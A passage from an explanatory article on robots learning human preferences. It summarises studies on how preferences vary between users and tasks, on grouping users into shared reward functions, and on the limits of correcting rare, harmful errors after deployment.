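Even a perfectly learned cost function may suit only the person who taught it. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) examines how preferences differ between people and between household tasks. After a pilot study with 10 people, 20 others used an interface to explore different ways for a robot arm to perform several tasks. They first demonstrated a task, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher, and the robot learned how they wanted it done. For the next task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse those preferences.

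Preferences differed between people, and between tasks for the same person, but there were some common trends, including a wish for smooth motion. According to a news release from the journal's publisher, ELSP, people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations. A robot that copied their demonstrations exactly would therefore have disappointed them.

The study covered only short tasks with a single arm. Some of the variety in preferences may also come from inconsistent answers, since people in Lyu and colleagues' study contradicted about a fifth of their earlier answers. But if preferences really do vary this much from person to person, a robot with one fixed cost function will annoy many users, and a robot that learns each user's preferences for each task will need a lot of feedback.

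Individual cost functions also take more work to check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which help people walk. In the United States, medical versions require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be impractical to repeat for every user. The researchers propose a compromise called PREC, which learns a few rewards for groups of similar users:

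1. A network learns to represent motions from everyone's recordings, without using their ratings.
2. The program assigns each person to the group whose current reward best explains which clips they rated good or bad.
3. It updates each group's reward using mainly the ratings of its own members, and a little of everyone else's so that small groups don't overfit.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, then trains one policy for each group.

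In four simulated walking and running tasks, 30 users rated 50 or 100 clips each. Dividing the users into three or five groups, each with its own policy, gave better results than a single shared policy or a separate one for each person, both on average and for the worst-off 30 percent of users. The shared policy averaged conflicting preferences, while 50 or 100 ratings were too few to learn a reliable reward for one person. With many more ratings per person, individual rewards might work as well as group ones.

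If the coffee robot's users were divided into two groups, those with a laptop weight of 0.3 could get the direct route A and those with a weight of 10 could get the wide detour C, instead of sharing a compromise. But someone with a weight of 2 would have to accept one of those two routes, and the designer still has to choose the number of groups.

All 30 users were computer programs that weighed three qualities of a motion, including stability and energy use. Kim and colleagues plan to test the method with real people and robots. If preferences vary as much between tasks as Hertel and colleagues found, people who belong in the same group for one task may belong in different groups for another.

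### Correcting the robot after deployment

All these problems may matter less for an interactive robot, which does not have to be right the first time. If the feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth, a carer would stop it, and the correction would supply the example missing from the training data. Preferences also change, so a robot has to keep learning or at least remain adjustable. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) describes a navigation system that can adapt to new preferences after training, without starting again.

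Correcting a robot's errors as they happen works well when the errors are frequent, visible and do little harm. An owner who dislikes how close an arm carrying coffee comes to a book can push it away, and loses nothing by waiting until it happens. However, more feedback does not always fix a flexible reward, as Tien and colleagues showed with 50 rounds of extra comparisons. A correction can also make the robot worse at something else. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) suggests measuring how far each new reward has moved from earlier versions that worked well, as a safeguard for systems that retrain often.

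Rare errors are harder to correct because people seldom see them. Suppose the arm spills coffee on the laptop once in 1,000 trips and makes ten trips a day. The owner would wait 100 days on average for the first spill, and the first correction would come after the coffee had ruined the laptop. To be 95 percent confident that spills are rarer than one in 1,000 trips, the owner would need about 3,000 trips without one, which would take ten months.

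A robot that scratches or feeds a patient could injure them with its first error. If the robot presses too hard, a carer who can't see the force may not correct it. Kim and colleagues point out that robots that learn from people while in use may also behave unsafely before they have had enough feedback. Showing people the planned motion in a simulator avoids some of this risk, but only if the simulator models the harm and people can recognise it on the screen.

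Hard constraints protect better against irreversible harm because they apply from the first trip. Tian and colleagues suggest that learned rewards and detailed criteria written in signal temporal logic could complement each other. The written criteria are easier to debug and need less data, but they have been hard to extend to everything that can happen outside a laboratory. The designer would still have to foresee each harm, since a rule against carrying coffee over the laptop wouldn't protect the phone.
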